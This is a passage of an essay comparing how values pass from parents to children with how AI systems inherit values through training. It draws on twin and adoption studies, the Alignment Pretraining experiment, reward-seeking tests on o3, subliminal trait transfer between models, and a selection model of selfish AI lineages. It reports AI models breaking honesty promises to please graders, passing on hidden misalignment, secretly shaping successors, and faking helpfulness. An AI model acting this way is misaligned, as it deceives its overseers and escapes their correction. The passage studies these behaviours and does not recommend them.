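The method's most disputed assumption is that identical twins do not have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins in ways that affect their politics. Parents may treat identical twins more alike, and the twins may see more of each other as adults. Alford and colleagues cite evidence that neither explains the greater similarity in their politics. Fraternal twins whose parents wrongly believe they are identical are still less alike than identical twins. Twins who see more of each other do not have more similar attitudes. Studies of twins who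 grew up apart also find the same gap between identical and fraternal pairs. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) later used new data to test purely environmental explanations for twins' similar politics and found little support for them.

The formulas also assume that parents do not choose each other for their politics and that the effects of genes add up. If conservatives tend to marry conservatives, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, and the formula wrongly counts some of their genetic similarity as an effect of shared surroundings. If genes have their effects only in particular combinations, the formula underestimates the effect of shared surroundings. For attitudes to pacifism, the correlations of 0.34 for identical twins and 0.15 for fraternal twins make shared surroundings responsible for −0.04 of the variation, which is impossible. That could be chance, or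 one of the assumptions could be slightly wrong. Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues responded to criticism of twin studies by adding the twins' parents and other siblings to the analysis, which makes it possible to check more of the assumptions.

Researchers can also separate the effects of genes and upbringing by studying adoptive families. Adoptive parents raise a child who did not get their genes, so any resemblance should come from upbringing. Suppose that, on some attitude, the correlation between parents and children is 0.35 in biological families and 0.15 in adoptive ones. Upbringing would then account for 0.15 and genes for the other 0.20. Since each parent passes on half of their genes, heritability would be twice 0.20, or 0.40. This calculation is wrong if agencies place children with parents who resemble their birth parents, or if adoptive homes are less varied than other homes. It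 also assumes that the same genes affect the attitude at the parents' age and at the children's.

*Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. For most of the seven political attitudes, both parents influenced their children through genes and in other ways. Genes had their largest effects on religiousness and social liberalism, while the environment parents provided mattered most for political orientation and egalitarianism.

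The balance between genes and upbringing seems to change when children leave home. *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes* (2009) found that family and other shared surroundings mattered in adolescence. In people who had left their parents' home, a sizeable genetic influence appeared in their early twenties and remained stable for the rest of their lives. A student who drops her father's opinions at 22 may be moving towards views that suit her own temperament, which she partly inherited from him. But the adoption study suggests that upbringing can still affect at least some attitudes after 30.

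### Learning from other adults and from peers

Children learn from other people as well as their parents. In the early 1980s, the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues borrowed terms from the study of disease to describe how culture spreads. Vertical transmission is learning from parents, oblique transmission is learning from other adults, such as teachers and priests, and horizontal transmission is learning from peers.

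The 1965 students probably didn't learn their trust in government from their parents, who were much more cynical. Among parents, 21% had the most cynical score on the scale, compared with 5% of students. Jennings and Niemi attributed much of the students' trust to schools, because civics lessons praised the political system and avoided controversy. They expected the students to become more cynical once they had some experience of adult life.

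Horizontal transmission is harder to measure because young people choose their friends. Ojeda and Hatemi note that young people tend to join groups that already share their views and then adopt more of the group's attitudes. If a teenager and her friends all oppose nuclear power, she may have picked up the view from them or chosen them because they agreed with her.

These routes affect continuity between generations in different ways. Imagine a village where one priest teaches every child the same faith, and the children ignore whatever their own parents add or leave out. Differences between parents would not predict differences between their children, so vertical transmission would be zero. Yet all the children would grow up with the faith of their parents' generation. Horizontal transmission can change beliefs much faster. If the village teenagers picked up a new creed from one another,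 it could reach all of them within a year, even if no adult believed it.

Vertical transmission, from parent to child, preserves little of what makes a family unusual on its own. Suppose religious devotion averages 5 on some scale, and for every point by which a parent differs from that average, the child differs by 0.4 points in the same direction, on average. This 0.4 is called the slope. It equals the correlation between parents and children if both generations are equally varied, and it falls within the range of correlations that Ojeda and Hatemi found for political party, 0.37 to 0.46.

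Now take a parent who scores 8, which is 3 points above average:

- child: 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.2
- grandchild: 5 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 5.48
- great-grandchild: 5 + 0.4 × 0.48 ≈ 5.19

After three generations, only about 6% of the original difference is left. These are expected scores, so a particular great-grandchild could still be very religious. The calculation assumes that grandparents have influence only through the parents and that the average stays at 5, although populations do change over time.

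The population does not become more alike as a result. With a correlation of 0.4, parents' scores account for only 16% of the variation among children (0.4 squared). The other 84% comes from elsewhere, so ordinary families keep producing unusually devout children and unusually sceptical ones. The great-grandchildren of the parent who scored 8 will, on average, score close to the mean for that parent's generation.

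### What all families share

A weak correlation between parents' and children's values shows only that knowing how some parents' values differ from other parents' is little help in predicting how their children's values will differ from other children's. The correlation can be weak even when children's values are close to their parents', because values that all families share do not affect it.

In the 1965 survey, parents and students rated eight groups, including Catholics, labour unions and big business, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The two generations' mean ratings differed by 2.2 points on average and by 5 at most, but the correlations between parents' ratings and their own children's ranged from 0.12 to 0.36. The correlation was lowest for big business, even though parents gave it an average rating of 64 and students 63.

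An invented example with four families shows how this can happen. The parents rate unions at 40, 60, 60 and 80, and their children, in the same order, rate them at 60, 40, 80 and 60. Both generations have an average of 60 and the same spread of opinion, but the correlation between parents and children is zero. Conversely, if every child rated unions exactly 20 points lower than their parent did, the correlation would be a perfect 1, although no child agreed with their parent.

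A low correlation between parents' and children's views can therefore occur whether the two generations' averages are close or far apart. Attitudes toward big business were weakly correlated within families, even though the generations' averages were nearly identical. Cynicism about government was about as weakly correlated, but the generations differed widely on average. Measuring how close children's values are to their parents' requires comparing their actual answers as well as the correlations.

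Heritability has the same limitation, because it measures only what accounts for differences between people. Genes are the reason people grow two hands, but the heritability of having two hands is close to zero, because most people with fewer lost one in an accident or were born without it for non-genetic reasons. A heritability of 0.32 for political attitudes means that genetic differences account for about a third of the differences between people in the population studied, not that a third of anyone's opinions come from genes. Twin studies can't measure the effect of genes that everyone has, such as those that may dispose nearly all people to love their children or to resent being cheated.

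Surveys also tend to leave out what people agree on, because a question that everyone answers the same way can't help explain why people differ. Jennings and Niemi deliberately excluded basic loyalty to the political system and concentrated on values that distinguish one person's politics from another's. Nearly all the evidence on inheritance in this area therefore concerns values that may matter less to most parents than honesty does. In Pew's 2022 survey, 35% of parents thought it extremely or very important that their children share their religious views, and 16% their political views. They placed much more importance on raising children who were honest, ethical, hardworking and ambitious.

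None of this proves that the shared baseline is large. The surveys included only humans, so they can't show how far human values are from those of another kind of mind. A Democrat and a Republican who look like opposites on a scale designed to separate them may look close together on one that also includes a being indifferent to pain, friendship and death. Ordinary life gives some reason to expect this, since parents in both parties comfort their crying children, mourn their dead and get angry when someone breaks a promise.

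The correlations measure only how much of what sets a family apart passes from parents to children, not the baseline of values that human families share. Low correlations therefore don't support the parity claim, because they don't show that people already accept successors who hold hardly any of their values. People can still object to AI systems on the ground that these would hold hardly any. AI systems would match human children in this respect only if they also shared the baseline.

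Much of that common inheritance does not depend on having children. In the example of the devout parent who scored 8, the parent's own child has an expected score of 6.2, which is 1.2 points closer to the parent's score than the 5 expected for a child picked at random from the same population. But other people's children also have whatever all human families share, so someone who never had children can expect to find it in the people who take over.

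## What AI systems inherit from people

Human families share a baseline of values, which children get from their genes and from growing up among other people. AI systems have no human genes, so they can acquire human values only through training. If they are to be heirs in the way children are, training has to provide what children get from both sources.

### Training compared with upbringing

A newborn has drives before anyone teaches it anything. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a theory by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, that divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part resembles a neural network that starts with random settings and adjusts them through experience. The steering part is mostly hardwired and determines what rewards the learning part. A language model also starts with random settings, but it has no counterpart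 to the steering part, and its developers decide what training rewards.

A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 130 million by age 18. Even a fairly small language model may train on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly three thousand times as much. Strangers wrote nearly all of it, so most of what a model learns from people is oblique transmission, like learning from teachers and priests. The developers' instructions are closer to what parents pass on. Unlike a child, who is also fed, comforted and told off, a language model encounters these things only in text.

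Developers control rewards much more closely than parents do. Byrnes's *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* points out that a parent can't see a child's thoughts and may praise a child who has just got away with something. The child may not enjoy the praise, either. But if a child enjoys defiant thoughts, her own brain rewards each one immediately, perhaps thousands of times a day. Developers can score every answer a model gives in training, and the score changes the model directly.

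Children and models both eventually face situations nobody prepared them for, and what they learned may not be what anyone meant to teach. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a game-playing program that its developers rewarded for collecting a coin. It learned to run to the right instead. Another program seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them.

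### What human writing passes on

To predict how a story continues, a model has to learn a lot about people. For example, it learns that a widow will probably grieve and that someone who breaks a promise will probably have to explain himself. Such knowledge makes up much of the baseline that surveys of parents and children leave out. But a model can predict what a mourner or a swindler will say without holding the values of either, so developers train it further to behave like one particular character.

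Some developers write down the character they want a model to have. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, describing the values and conduct it hopes they will have. Anthropic also uses the document in training. Much of it explains the reasons for those values, as a patient parent might. Few parents are this explicit, and many children misjudge their parents' politics. A model trained on its constitution can probably describe it accurately, but it may not hold those values, just as a child can recite a catechism without believing it.

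Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model's conduct depends on what its training text says about AI. They trained four versions of a small language model. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI and of sinister non-human minds, such as HAL 9000, removed. They trained the last two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

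Each version then answered 4,174 questions in the role of an AI assistant, choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action. One question was about succession. The assistant is designing the model that will replace it, and can make that model either faithful to the developers' stated goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's own values. The table gives the share of questions on which each version chose the misaligned action.

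| What the model read about AI | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that stories about bad AI make models worse. The fall to 6% is much stronger evidence that good examples help, because the added documents did not cover those situations. The version trained on little text about AI also did fairly well. It may have drawn on how decent people behave in the rest of its training data, which would be modest evidence that AI systems inherit some of their behavior from people.

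The effect of good examples survived further training. Tice and colleagues gave all four versions the same conversation and safety training, then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The version trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the version trained on text about bad AI also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because early exposure to bad conduct makes it easier to train away.

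These models were far weaker than the leading ones, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The experiment also left out the kinds of reinforcement learning that leading companies now use. The researchers decided what the added documents would teach but had other AI systems write them, so the examples that changed the models' conduct most were not human writing.

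Researchers have also compared the values of finished models with those of people. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently, as if they ranked all outcomes on a single scale. Few people would defend some of the rankings, such as placing the value of lives in some countries far above that of lives in others. Training one model on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly made it less politically biased.

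Surveys that match AI models to the cultures whose answers theirs most resemble depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that changing the format of the questions changed the results, and that a model that resembled a culture on some issues might not resemble it on others. A finding that a model "thinks like" Danes or Brazilians may therefore reflect the questionnaire as much as the model.

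These comparisons have the same main weakness as the surveys of parents and children, which is that they mostly cover matters on which people differ. A model could match the average American's views on immigration and still be indifferent to pain, while a model with unusual politics could share nearly all of people's more important values. Copying causes another problem, because a million copies of a model that exactly matched the average voter would have little of the disagreement found among a million voters.

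### Pulling the lever without the machinery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued against the comparison with upbringing in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The name comes from a science-fiction plot in which a captain boards an enemy ship that can pass through asteroids, removes the lever that controls this power, and installs it on his own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. In reality, the lever would be useless without the machinery it controlled.

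Yudkowsky thinks people are mistaken when they propose to raise a kind AI in a kind home, because an AI would lack the inherited machinery that makes children respond to kindness. Parents overlook this machinery because nearly every child has it. They credit the home instead, since they can see it and homes vary. Twin studies also miss the machinery, because they measure only what explains differences between people.

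A learner that responds to its surroundings needs more machinery than one that behaves the same way everywhere. An animal that grows thick fur only in winter needs a way to detect cold and a mechanism that grows fur in response. Absorbing a culture requires far more machinery, which fish lack, so a fish cannot be raised to follow a religion. A learner's response can also differ from what it was exposed to. Children who grow up hearing a jumble of half-languages develop a full language with its own grammar, and Soviet schooling failed to produce selfless workers. Yudkowsky concludes that programmers do not automatically pass kindness on to an AI, and that it would be easier to build an AI that is always kind than one that becomes kind if people treat it well.

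Language models are a problem for the strongest version of this argument. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* behaved differently after training on stories, although nobody had written code for learning from stories. Training on text had evidently produced machinery that responded to them. In 2008 it was natural to suppose that programmers would have to write any such machinery by hand.

The analogy holds in a more limited form. Evolution shaped children's responses over a very long history of living in groups, whereas a language model's responses come from training to predict text and then to earn high scores. The same experience may therefore affect them differently. For example, a child who receives many apologies may learn to forgive, but a model that reads a million apologies learns to write them, and the rest of its training determines whether it learns anything else.

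In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes makes a related argument about hypothetical AI that learns much as a brain does. He recalls families who raised wolves or chimpanzees from birth with love and firm boundaries, and in some cases the animal eventually tore someone's limbs off. He proposes that good character requires both suitable inborn social instincts and suitable experience.

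Byrnes supports this with evidence about heredity. Within the normal range of homes, he argues, adult personality depends significantly on genes and very little on how parents raised their children. He thinks people still learn their characters, but they keep learning all their lives, and genes influence what they find rewarding. A child picks up habits that feel rewarding around her parents, but if she later moves to a distant city, other habits suit her better and the old ones fade. The character of an AI that kept learning in this way would likewise come to depend on its built-in rewards and the world it worked in, whatever its "childhood" had been like.

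The research on politics and religion, however, found lasting effects of upbringing as well as genes. Byrnes also accepts that childhood matters when conditions differ greatly, as between distant cultures or in the worst Romanian orphanages. Childhood could matter more for AI than for people, because an AI might take irreversible actions early or rewrite itself in a way that permanently fixed its first desires.

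The argument from heredity applies less well to today's language models because their developers choose the rewards. *Nature less than nurture for AIs* therefore argues that upbringing matters more for AI than for people. In the discussion below it, a critic compares this to raising a rock in a loving family. When someone objects that an AI isn't a rock, the critic replies that an AI learns nothing from its surroundings until someone specifies how to turn events into rewards or penalties. The defender answers that training a model to predict the next word already does this. It does, but it rewards accurate prediction of whatever people write, including cruel text.

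Control over an AI's rewards is of limited use to developers who don't know what to reward. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says nobody has yet solved the problem of writing code that would give a brain-like AI good social motives. Parents have never had to solve this problem because their children are born with working social drives.

### Learning to please the grader

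In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The developers may want the model to solve problems honestly. But as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that works out what the grader rewards, and does that, will score just as well.

Højmark and colleagues found a way to tell the two apart. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave the copies coding tasks in which a model had to choose between finishing and keeping an explicit promise to be honest.

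The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The belief about the grader thus changed the rate by 16 percentage points in the early version and 78 in the late version. On 14 other coding tests, the grader's influence also tended to grow during training, though by different amounts, while beliefs about other parties' preferences mattered about as much at the end as at the beginning.

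Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues found that beliefs about the grader shifted the behavior of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, by 33 points on average. The shift was 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests for higher scores.

Companies add safety training before they release a model, so the o3 that people used may have behaved better than it did before that training. But safety training also uses graders. It could give a model honest habits, or it could teach the model that graders reward honesty in certain situations. Because these outcomes are hard to tell apart from outside, good test results are weaker evidence of trustworthiness than they seem.

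Many children behave better when an adult is watching, but a boy who is fond of his sister has a reason to be kind to her even when nobody will praise him. A model that keeps promises only to get a grader's reward has not inherited the value of keeping promises, however often it keeps them.

### AI systems that learn from other AI systems

People may also be less directly involved in raising later AI systems if AI takes over more of the research behind them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported a test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

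According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic warned that if AI systems came to develop their successors on their own, rare cases of misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood".

One AI system can pass traits to another without mentioning them. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a "teacher" model that it loved some animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. After discarding anything except numbers, they trained a "student" model on the lists. When they asked the student to name its favourite animal, it often chose the teacher's. Broadly misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with sinister associations.

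Ordinary prose can also carry such preferences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a preference for dolphins faithfully reworded sentences, including hostile ones about dolphins. A student model trained on the rewordings still acquired the preference, even though someone checking them for bias would have found only criticism of dolphins.

Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning happens. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a popular shortcut that leaves a model's original settings alone and trains a small add-on. With a medium-sized add-on, a student model's chance of mentioning wolves when asked about its favourite animal rose from 9% to 50%. It fell to 13% when they left out the standard instruction that had opened every training example, and the effect vanished when they trained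 the whole model instead.

Tang and Anand (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the effect was more widespread, with preferences passing between models that differed in their starting settings, training text, size or design. Transfer was most consistent when the student wrote the examples and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word, a method that developers increasingly use. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that hidden traits became easier to detect in the student as teacher-written data increased, although the results were noisier when teacher and student came from different model families.

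Inherited biases are also hard to detect. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites an experiment in which a plain set of concise answers carried biases between families of models, and none of the defences the experimenters tried reliably found them in the data. The exact conditions are still uncertain, but AI systems can sometimes inherit traits from one another that no person chose or noticed.

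Human families also pass on unnoticed traits through their genes. But each child inherits the shared human baseline again at birth, so even a family with odd customs has recognisably human great-grandchildren. An AI lineage has no such guarantee. If each generation kept 95% of the previous one's human values, and nothing replaced the rest, about 60% would be left after ten generations. Developers can replace some of the loss by training each new model on human writing, as they do now, but they would have to keep choosing to do so.

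### When people no longer decide which AI systems multiply

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask how natural selection would affect AI conduct. In their mathematical model, AI systems that share the same underlying technology form a lineage, and each round of training and deployment is one generation. A round takes between three months and a year, so one human generation spans roughly 25 to 120 AI generations. In every round, an AI system either spends some of its resources helping people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or uses them all to make more copies of itself.

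Being useful to humanity helps a lineage of AI systems compete only if people favour the systems that helped. Otherwise, if AI systems make people richer and people then build more data centres, selfish lineages benefit as much as helpful ones. Such favour matters most after a shared disaster, such as a fault that disables a whole lineage at once. If people mainly repair the helpful systems, helping works like insurance, because it is a disadvantage in ordinary times but can save the lineage after a disaster.

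Suppose people can tell perfectly which systems have helped, and repairs are the only reward they offer. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster in each AI generation, *c* the share of resources that helping costs, and *a* the lineage's ability to repair itself, as a fraction of the repair that people can provide. The share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is then *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × *a*, or zero if this is negative and 1 if it is more than 1. With a 5% chance of disaster and a cost of 10%:

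- no ability to self-repair: 0.05/0.10 = 0.50
- a fifth of the human ability: 0.50 − 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.31
- just over half of the human ability: 0.50 − 0.95 × 0.53 ≈ 0

Aligned behaviour can therefore lose its advantage well before AI systems are as good at repairing themselves as people are. Even with no self-repair, and with the same numbers, selection favours no aligned behaviour if people direct their help correctly less than about 74% of the time.

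Both conditions could weaken over time. AI lineages could devote resources to repairing themselves, or grow so numerous that each received too little human help. People might also stop checking which systems had helped, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. Even if some aligned behaviour survived, it might be too little to keep the human population from shrinking.

While people still control which systems get copied, they can penalise selfish ones, but harsher penalties aren't always better. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, people misjudge 10% of systems, helping uses 10% of a system's resources, and faking helpfulness uses 15%. Genuinely helpful systems do best only if the penalty cuts a selfish system's copying by between about 12% and 56%. If the penalty is smaller, selfish systems do better. If it is larger, systems that fake helpfulness do better, because genuinely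 helpful ones are sometimes penalised by mistake.

Once human control ends, it no longer affects which kind of AI system selection favours, only how common each kind is at that point. Aligned behaviour persists if AI systems still need human help and people still direct that help accurately. Otherwise, the least helpful kind of system remaining gradually takes over. Aligned behaviour then eventually disappears if some systems are entirely selfish, but if all of them are fairly helpful and no worse ones arise, it falls only to the level of the least helpful kind.

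The decline might be hard to notice at first. Suppose helping reduces a system's number of successors by 5%, disasters are rare, there are 50 AI generations in a human one, and people no longer favour helpful systems. The ratio of fully helpful to selfish systems would then fall to about 8% of its previous value in each human generation. A lead of 1,000 to 1 would shrink to 77 to 1 after one human generation and about 6 to 1 after two. After three, selfish systems would outnumber helpful ones by about two to one. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, where people went on favouring helpful systems to some extent, the average share of aligned behaviour was still at least 87% one human generation after control ended. It was falling towards a level between 20% and 48%, but typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close.

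Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so the model can't predict when any of this would happen. It also treats helpfulness as a fixed tendency that AI systems pass on to their copies, and leaves out systems that plan ahead. A system that cared about people might try to make sure its successors did too, even if this put its own lineage at some disadvantage.

Human children also stop needing their parents' help, but what they inherit changes slowly by comparison. Someone who expects her great-grandchildren to share most of her basic values is relying on three generations of inheritance. At Lo and Zhao's rates, an AI lineage could go through 75 to 360 generations in the same time.

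## Whether changing human values make AI successors no worse

The risk that AI lineages would drift from human values counts against AI succession only if human descendants would stay closer to those values. Robin Hanson doubts they would. He argues that human values have already changed enormously and would keep changing even if nobody built another AI system.

### Hanson's argument from value drift

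Value drift is change in a population's values over time that does not come from better reasoning. Hanson's argument has three premises:

1. Human culture is very plastic. Anthropologists have found huge differences between societies in what people value.
2. Over the past 100,000 years, cultures have changed at rates that roughly track technological and economic growth.
3. Growth will probably become more than fifty times faster within the next century or so.

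If all three are true, human descendants will soon have very different values from people alive today, making them "unaligned" in the same sense that people worry AI will be. If the change is fast enough, these descendants will also live alongside many of today's people and be more powerful than them. Hanson suspects that much of the fear of AI is fear of the future, which people usually imagine too vaguely to find frightening.

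Hanson made the same case in a series of debates, which the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Hanson told Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, that ancient people would be upset to find their descendants ignoring their gods, talking back to authority and caring more about romance than family duty. He complained that people demand far more loyalty and similarity from AI systems than from their own grandchildren.

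The argument supports the parity claim by lowering the standard for AI. AI successors would need to share only as many of today's values as human descendants would, rather than most of them. Hanson expects them to meet this standard because, as he writes in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), developers will shape AI systems to think and act roughly like humans so that they can fill roles designed for humans.

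### How much human values change

The AI researcher Katja Grace raised an objection to Hanson in another of the debates. She suggested that people may change what they pursue as a means to something else, while core values such as the wish to be happy stay much the same. Hanson replied that ancient people cared little about happiness compared with people today.

Surveys show how much values have changed in recent decades, though they can't settle what the ancients wanted. *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024) reports on a study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and a colleague, which used answers to 40 World Values Survey questions from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Between the first survey in each country and the latest, the share of people who thought obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Hanson notes in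 *World Value Drift* that rich Western countries became much more accepting of homosexuality, divorce and euthanasia, while average views on these matters stayed fairly stable in Asia and Africa. The spread between countries' views on homosexuality grew by 141%.

These results support the first premise, since views on sex and family changed greatly within one lifetime. But they also show that values can hold steady for forty years while technology changes everywhere. Old differences can last much longer. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a study of how to evaluate AI systems across cultures, notes that historical religious traditions still show in the map of national values that researchers draw from the survey.

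Like the studies of parents and children, the survey leaves out most of the baseline that people share, so it can't show whether that baseline has changed. Hanson himself told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that laughter, anger, love, law and language exist for functional reasons, so future people will probably have some version of them. On this view, human values are less changeable than the first premise suggests, although Hanson expects future love and laughter to differ from ours.

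### Whether values keep pace with growth

In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson says the world economy now doubles about every 15 years. A few hundred years ago it doubled every 1,000 years, and 20,000 years ago every 250,000 years. If values changed strictly in step with growth, they would have changed as much in the past thirty years as in two thousand years when the economy doubled every 1,000 years, because each period contains two doublings. But Christianity and Islam both arose and spread across continents during that slower period, and it is hard to believe that people's values have changed that much in the past thirty years. Hanson claims only a rough match, so this does not refute him, but it suggests that a lot besides growth affects values.

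Recent evidence on whether economic growth changes values is mixed. According to *Cultures as networks of cultural traits* (2020), researchers created the World Values Survey to test whether economic conditions were changing basic values in industrialised countries, and its first round found evidence of shifts between generations. Countries with similar incomes also tend to have similar values, as Hanson would expect. But although wealth per person grew by similar amounts in Hong Kong and Canada between 2000 and 2020, their values changed differently. Acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada, and the importance people placed on hard work in children fell in Canada but rose in Hong Kong. Growth may make some changes in values possible, but it doesn't seem to determine their speed or direction.

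The third premise is a forecast. By Hanson's figures, growth has already sped up twice, first by a factor of about 250 and then by about 67, so a further fiftyfold increase would be in line with the earlier ones. The economy would then double every three or four months. Two earlier jumps are very little evidence about whether a third will happen, let alone whether it will happen this century.

The forecast also weakens the comparison, because AI is one of the most plausible causes of such growth. Hanson's essay in Quillette describes an economy dominated by AI growing so fast that living people see changes that would otherwise have taken thousands of years. Aaronson told him that it was hard even to imagine technology advancing without leading to AI. If human values would have drifted at today's pace without AI, the extra drift is one of the downsides of building it. Nobody can then excuse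 AI succession by saying that those values were going to change that fast anyway.

### Adults who rarely change their minds

Even if growth became fifty times faster, people might not change their values fifty times faster. That depends largely on whether adults revise their values or keep the ones they grew up with.

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), the sociologists Stephen Vaisey and Kevin Kiley studied this with the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times, about two years apart. If people change their minds for good, their answers should be more alike in consecutive interviews than in the first and last. If they have settled views and only waver from day to day, their answers should be about equally alike in any two interviews. Vaisey and Kiley tested both patterns on 183 questions asked of up to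 three groups of people, which gave them 536 sets of answers.

Settled views fitted the data better in 71% of cases and lasting change in 16%, with the rest unclear. Only three questions showed lasting change in all three groups. They asked whether people read a newspaper, had a gun at home and went to bars, which are matters of habit and property more than values. The method counted a case as lasting change even if only a few people had changed, so 16% probably overstates how often adults revise their views. But *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) had used a different method on the same questions and found lasting change on some of those about gay rights.

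If most adults keep the outlook they formed when young, a population's values change mainly as young people replace old ones, which takes decades however fast the economy grows. Hanson could reply that each generation might differ far more from its parents if it grew up in an economy that doubled several times a year. Adults might change more too. Vaisey and Kiley followed each person for only about four years, and they accept that major public events can change adults' views permanently. Growth that fast would certainly be such an event. Still, for values to keep pace with a fiftyfold speed-up, people would have to go through three hundred years of change in six years, and nothing in this evidence suggests that human populations can do that.

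### Why drift could be a reason to care more

Suppose that Hanson is right on all three points. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the possibility that future humans will want things that people today would, even after careful thought, find utterly worthless. He argues that this would give anyone who cares about the future a reason to exert more influence over the values of human descendants, not a reason to care less about the values of AI.

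This reply does not refute the claim that AI successors would be no worse than human descendants. If both would make the future worthless, the claim is true. But the argument for accepting AI successors also assumes that losing influence to later human generations is acceptable. Severe drift in human values would undermine that assumption, since people accept their descendants partly because they do not expect them to have monstrous values.

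Carlsmith also thinks Hanson says too little to show that AI systems would end up close to people. A system can be trained to be useful in a human economy without being given human values. Hanson relies on law and social pressure to keep AI systems peaceful, as they do most people, but these may not restrain systems that hold most of the real power.

People do judge human heirs by their values, which weakens Hanson's charge of a double standard. Patel made this point to Sutton with the example of a Nazi generation. Sutton replied that much depends on how someone feels about change, and he is open to it because he thinks the world is "pretty bad". Patel answered that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that a Russian tired of the tsar would still have been wise to ask which kind to expect. A worse present leaves more ways to improve it, but there may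 still be many ways to make it worse.

### What the ancient Greeks would think

Hanson's most persuasive argument is historical. People in the past might well have voted against the modern world if they could have foreseen it, and people today are glad they never had the chance. It seems ungrateful to deny later generations the same freedom to differ from their ancestors.

Carlsmith thinks this gratitude proves nothing. Almost anyone is glad to have been created instead of someone with different values. If people accidentally filled the future with beings who wanted to cause as much suffering as possible, those beings would be grateful too. A better test is whether the ancient Greeks themselves would, on reflection, be glad that later people did not keep Greek values.

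Aristotle defended slavery. If he would have changed his mind once someone explained why no person is by nature another's property, then it would have been a mistake by his own standards for him to stop later people from abolishing it. Mowshowitz expects that most ancient people would change their minds in a similar way. He thinks they would see a lot of good in the modern world after the initial shock, and that someone who had worshipped Apollo for practical reasons would stop once those reasons had gone.

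Hanson disagrees. He thinks argument has done little to change values and that people mostly adjust to the world around them. But he faces a difficulty whether or not the Greeks would come to approve of modern values. If they would, much of what he calls drift is change they would welcome, and history is a reason for confidence in human descendants. If they would be horrified even after they understood everything, then by their own standards they had good reason to want more influence over the future, and people today would be in the same position with their own descendants.

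Nobody can run this test, and Carlsmith only suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be. He also admits some discomfort with controlling what future people value, regardless of the test's result. But the test could apply to AI systems as well as humans. If people today would, after reflection, approve of what AI systems came to value, the difference from present values would be a poor reason to reject them.

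Hanson has since become much more worried about human drift. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that human cultures drift faster than they did centuries ago, that there are fewer distinct cultures, and that those that fail are less likely to be eliminated. He thinks they are plausibly drifting away from values that help a society survive, and counts falling birth rates among the results. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* describes how his writing became darker in tone and quotes him saying he "can't stay loyal" to his culture. He is concerned with whether cultures can survive, not whether people today would approve of them. Still, someone who fears that human values are drifting somewhere bad can hardly use that drift to reassure people about AI.

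### Whose values die with a generation

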